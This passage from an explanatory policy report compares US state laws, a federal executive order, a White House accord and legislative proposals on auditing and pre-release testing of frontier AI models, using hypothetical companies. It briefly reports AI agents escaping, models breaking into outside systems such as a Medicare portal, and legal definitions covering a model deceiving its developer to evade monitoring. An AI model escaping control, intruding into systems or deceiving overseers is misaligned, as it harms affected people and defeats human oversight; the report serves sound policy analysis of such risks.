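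The practical argument for the Commission's reading is that a provider can't properly assess a finished model's risks if it ignored them during training, and that the damage may already have happened by the release date. The argument against it is that a regulator can't recall a product that nobody has sold. If the Commission loses this argument in court, the Act would constrain models least before release, when they often have the fewest safeguards.

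Even a recall may achieve little in such a case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. This requirement would also apply to the next model, and it addresses the fault that let the agents out.

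## What do American laws and agreements require?

No American law requires an outside audit of a foundation model before its release. Three states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois, one of the three, will also require a yearly audit of whether developers follow what they published. The federal government relies on voluntary testing and on promises that six companies made to the White House.

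### Three state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which follows much of that advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

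New York's law also became milder. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no such ban and is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then copied most of this framework and added the audit requirement. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

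All three laws place their main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk) and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The laws don't cover bias or harm to a few users at a time.

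| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, of compliance with the rules on frameworks and disclosure |
| What the developer publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
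| What the state receives privately | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

In the report with each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Marlow could apparently comply by stating that none did. But it couldn't claim an evaluation that never happened, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. They also require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so Marlow's promise to test a model before staff use it would become legally binding once the promise was in its framework.

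New York, California and Illinois share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore might not have had to tell any of the three states that its models had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

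The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any large frontier developer, while the EU can fine a provider 3%. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company may care more about bad publicity, or about private lawsuits under other laws, where a violation could count against it.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This resembles licensing, but neither state can refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The statement only has to identify the company, its main owners and some people to contact. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

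These laws affect people far beyond the three states, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

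### California's "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer and colleagues argue that because AI changes so fast, regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Under it, companies design their own safeguards, because they know the technology best, and disclose their reasons for them, and government bodies check what they disclose.

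The report is partly a guide for the officials who must implement SB 53. They have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a safety framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also think California needs to go beyond SB 53 by expanding its capacity to evaluate models, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

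SB 53 is much weaker on the "verify" half of "trust but verify". Officials receive documents that the developer wrote. They can compare these documents with each other and sue over a false statement, but the law gives them no auditor to find out whether a statement is false. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap.

California and Illinois both protect employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger, but only if they report it to certain people. The Illinois law covers reports to state and federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee dismissed after communicating with METR, the situation Tomek Korbak describes, would apparently get no protection from this law.

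Several of the Carnegie report's writers have a stake in its subject. One works at Transluce, which evaluates models, and others have since moved to Anthropic and to the California office that receives incident reports. Few of them had an incentive to conclude that outside evaluation isn't worth the money, though this doesn't undermine the report's argument.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

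The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that each large developer hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Suppose Marlow hires Calder for this job. Calder would check whether Marlow had published a framework covering the ten required subjects, followed it, updated it, and issued a proper report with each new model. Calder would also have to assess Marlow's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. It would then report whether Marlow had "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements.

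This is what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. It checks whether Marlow followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If Marlow had set its hacking threshold at 35 networks instead of 20, Calder could find full compliance even though Tern went on sale without a filter. Marlow could even raise the threshold between audits, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Audits are also scheduled by date rather than by release, so Tern could be on the market for most of a year before Calder looked at how Marlow had approved it.

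Marlow must give Calder all the material "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything Marlow publishes under the Act. Marlow may require Calder to read the material on Marlow's premises and may restrict copying and notes. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. Marlow could argue that Calder doesn't need to query Tern to check whether a form was signed, though Calder could reply that it can't confirm a test result without repeating the test.

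To protect Calder's independence, the Act prohibits Calder and Marlow from having a financial interest in each other and bans pay that depends on the audit's result. It also requires Calder to disclose its conflicts of interest. But no inspector repeats Calder's work. Marlow also still chooses Calder, pays it and can replace it next year, which is close to the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

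Marlow has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the Act lets Marlow redact their copy on the same grounds. The state would be better informed under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which would sometimes give regulators the full version.

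Even so, Illinois will make public a signed yearly opinion on whether each of the largest developers keeps its promises, which is rare now. A finding that Marlow broke its own framework would also give the attorney general grounds to sue. The first reports probably won't appear until well into 2028, because the requirements to have a framework and to hire an auditor take effect on the same day.

### Standards for the auditors

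Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for AI. California is setting standards for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

Newsom approved two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ enough experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Auditors may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on their findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that, for example, misrepresents its qualifications or lets its cybersecurity lapse. Working groups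 that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A developer might still choose to be audited, because an audit that follows the standards counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, so the person suing could still win against a developer with a clean audit. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a much stronger defence, which critics feared would let companies avoid liability by paying for certification.

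The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, though registration alone won't show that an auditor is competent. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit in California without registering. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them.

Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license independent AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

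The California and Illinois laws could work well together, since a developer could meet its duty in Illinois by hiring an auditor that California has approved. However, California's criteria are due on the same day that the duty in Illinois begins, so some developers will probably choose their first auditors before any state has approved one.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The main federal measure on testing before release is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which sets up a voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early government access to models. Thirty days is about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days, but in the American scheme it is a maximum.

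A government test has an advantage over Calder's because officials can use classified knowledge of how real attackers work. But a hospital considering Tern may never learn what the officials found, and the order does not make a release depend on the result.

The government may have more influence in practice than the order gives it, as its two interventions before mid-July suggest. A company that wants government contracts or fears a stricter law may find it hard to refuse a request. Such informal pressure can stop a dangerous release quickly. But it comes without published criteria or a right of appeal, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials acted because of the danger or for political reasons.

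### The White House accord

On 29 September, after months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Its text is one page long. Mascellino describes its four layers: the company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The internal team's role resembles an internal audit function, which few AI developers had promised before.

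Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories disagree about what should follow it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows for later laws or regulations.

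The accord originally had no deadlines. A government task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which Stan lists.

| Layer | Deadline | What each company still decides |
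|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What its minimum standards are |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Who is on it |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, on what terms, and when the audit must finish |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether to meet on time |

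Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when few auditors will have had time to find much. An early start could still help if the auditors can comment on the standards while the companies are writing them, although they would then be auditing rules they had helped design.

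Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the company's new team and its auditor are there "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading reports to testing every model. Avani Desai complains that the accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor, and the December statement doesn't either. Neither the four layers nor the deadlines include a promise to publish what the auditor finds.

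This may have made the accord easy to sign. Meta signed it but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which has detailed commitments on outside testing. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord.

State law could give the accord a little legal force. A company that falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk might violate California's ban on misleading statements, but failing to hire an auditor would break only the accord.

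### Who could stop a release?

People who want more than the accord requires disagree about who should make the final decision. Anthropic has proposed giving the government a limited power to block models. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

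Involving a court would protect companies from politically motivated orders, but the effectiveness of the blocking power that Amodei supports would depend on what the government has to prove. Calder's 300 failed attempts couldn't rule out a dangerous success rate for help with biological weapons, but a judge could hardly call that evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The draft would therefore work better against a model already shown to be dangerous than against one that nobody understood.

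The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced system. They would not have to pass the tests, but releasing a system without taking part would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times the penalty in Illinois for failing to file a disclosure statement.

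Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body draws on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them, and the firms fund it. A similar body for AI would have the same advantages in pay and speed as the oversight board that Brundage and colleagues recommend. But it would depend on money from the companies it judged, so its government supervisor would need to be willing to overrule it.

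FINRA is powerful because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels can't stay in business. Hassabis's reviews would be voluntary at first, so a developer could ignore a result it disliked or leave. Even if Congress later made membership compulsory, a private body might not be able to block a model by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission has had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body would probably need similar government review before its refusal took effect, and that review would have to be fast if the model was about to go on sale.

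| Law, agreement or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a release because of danger |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Enacted; California's is in force | Nobody; attorneys general can seek penalties for violations |
| June executive order | In effect; testing is voluntary | Nobody under the order itself |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | A court, at the government's request |
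| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Introduced in 2025 | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the testing |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Nobody at first; possibly the body and its supervisor later |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, just as the companies' first auditors start work.
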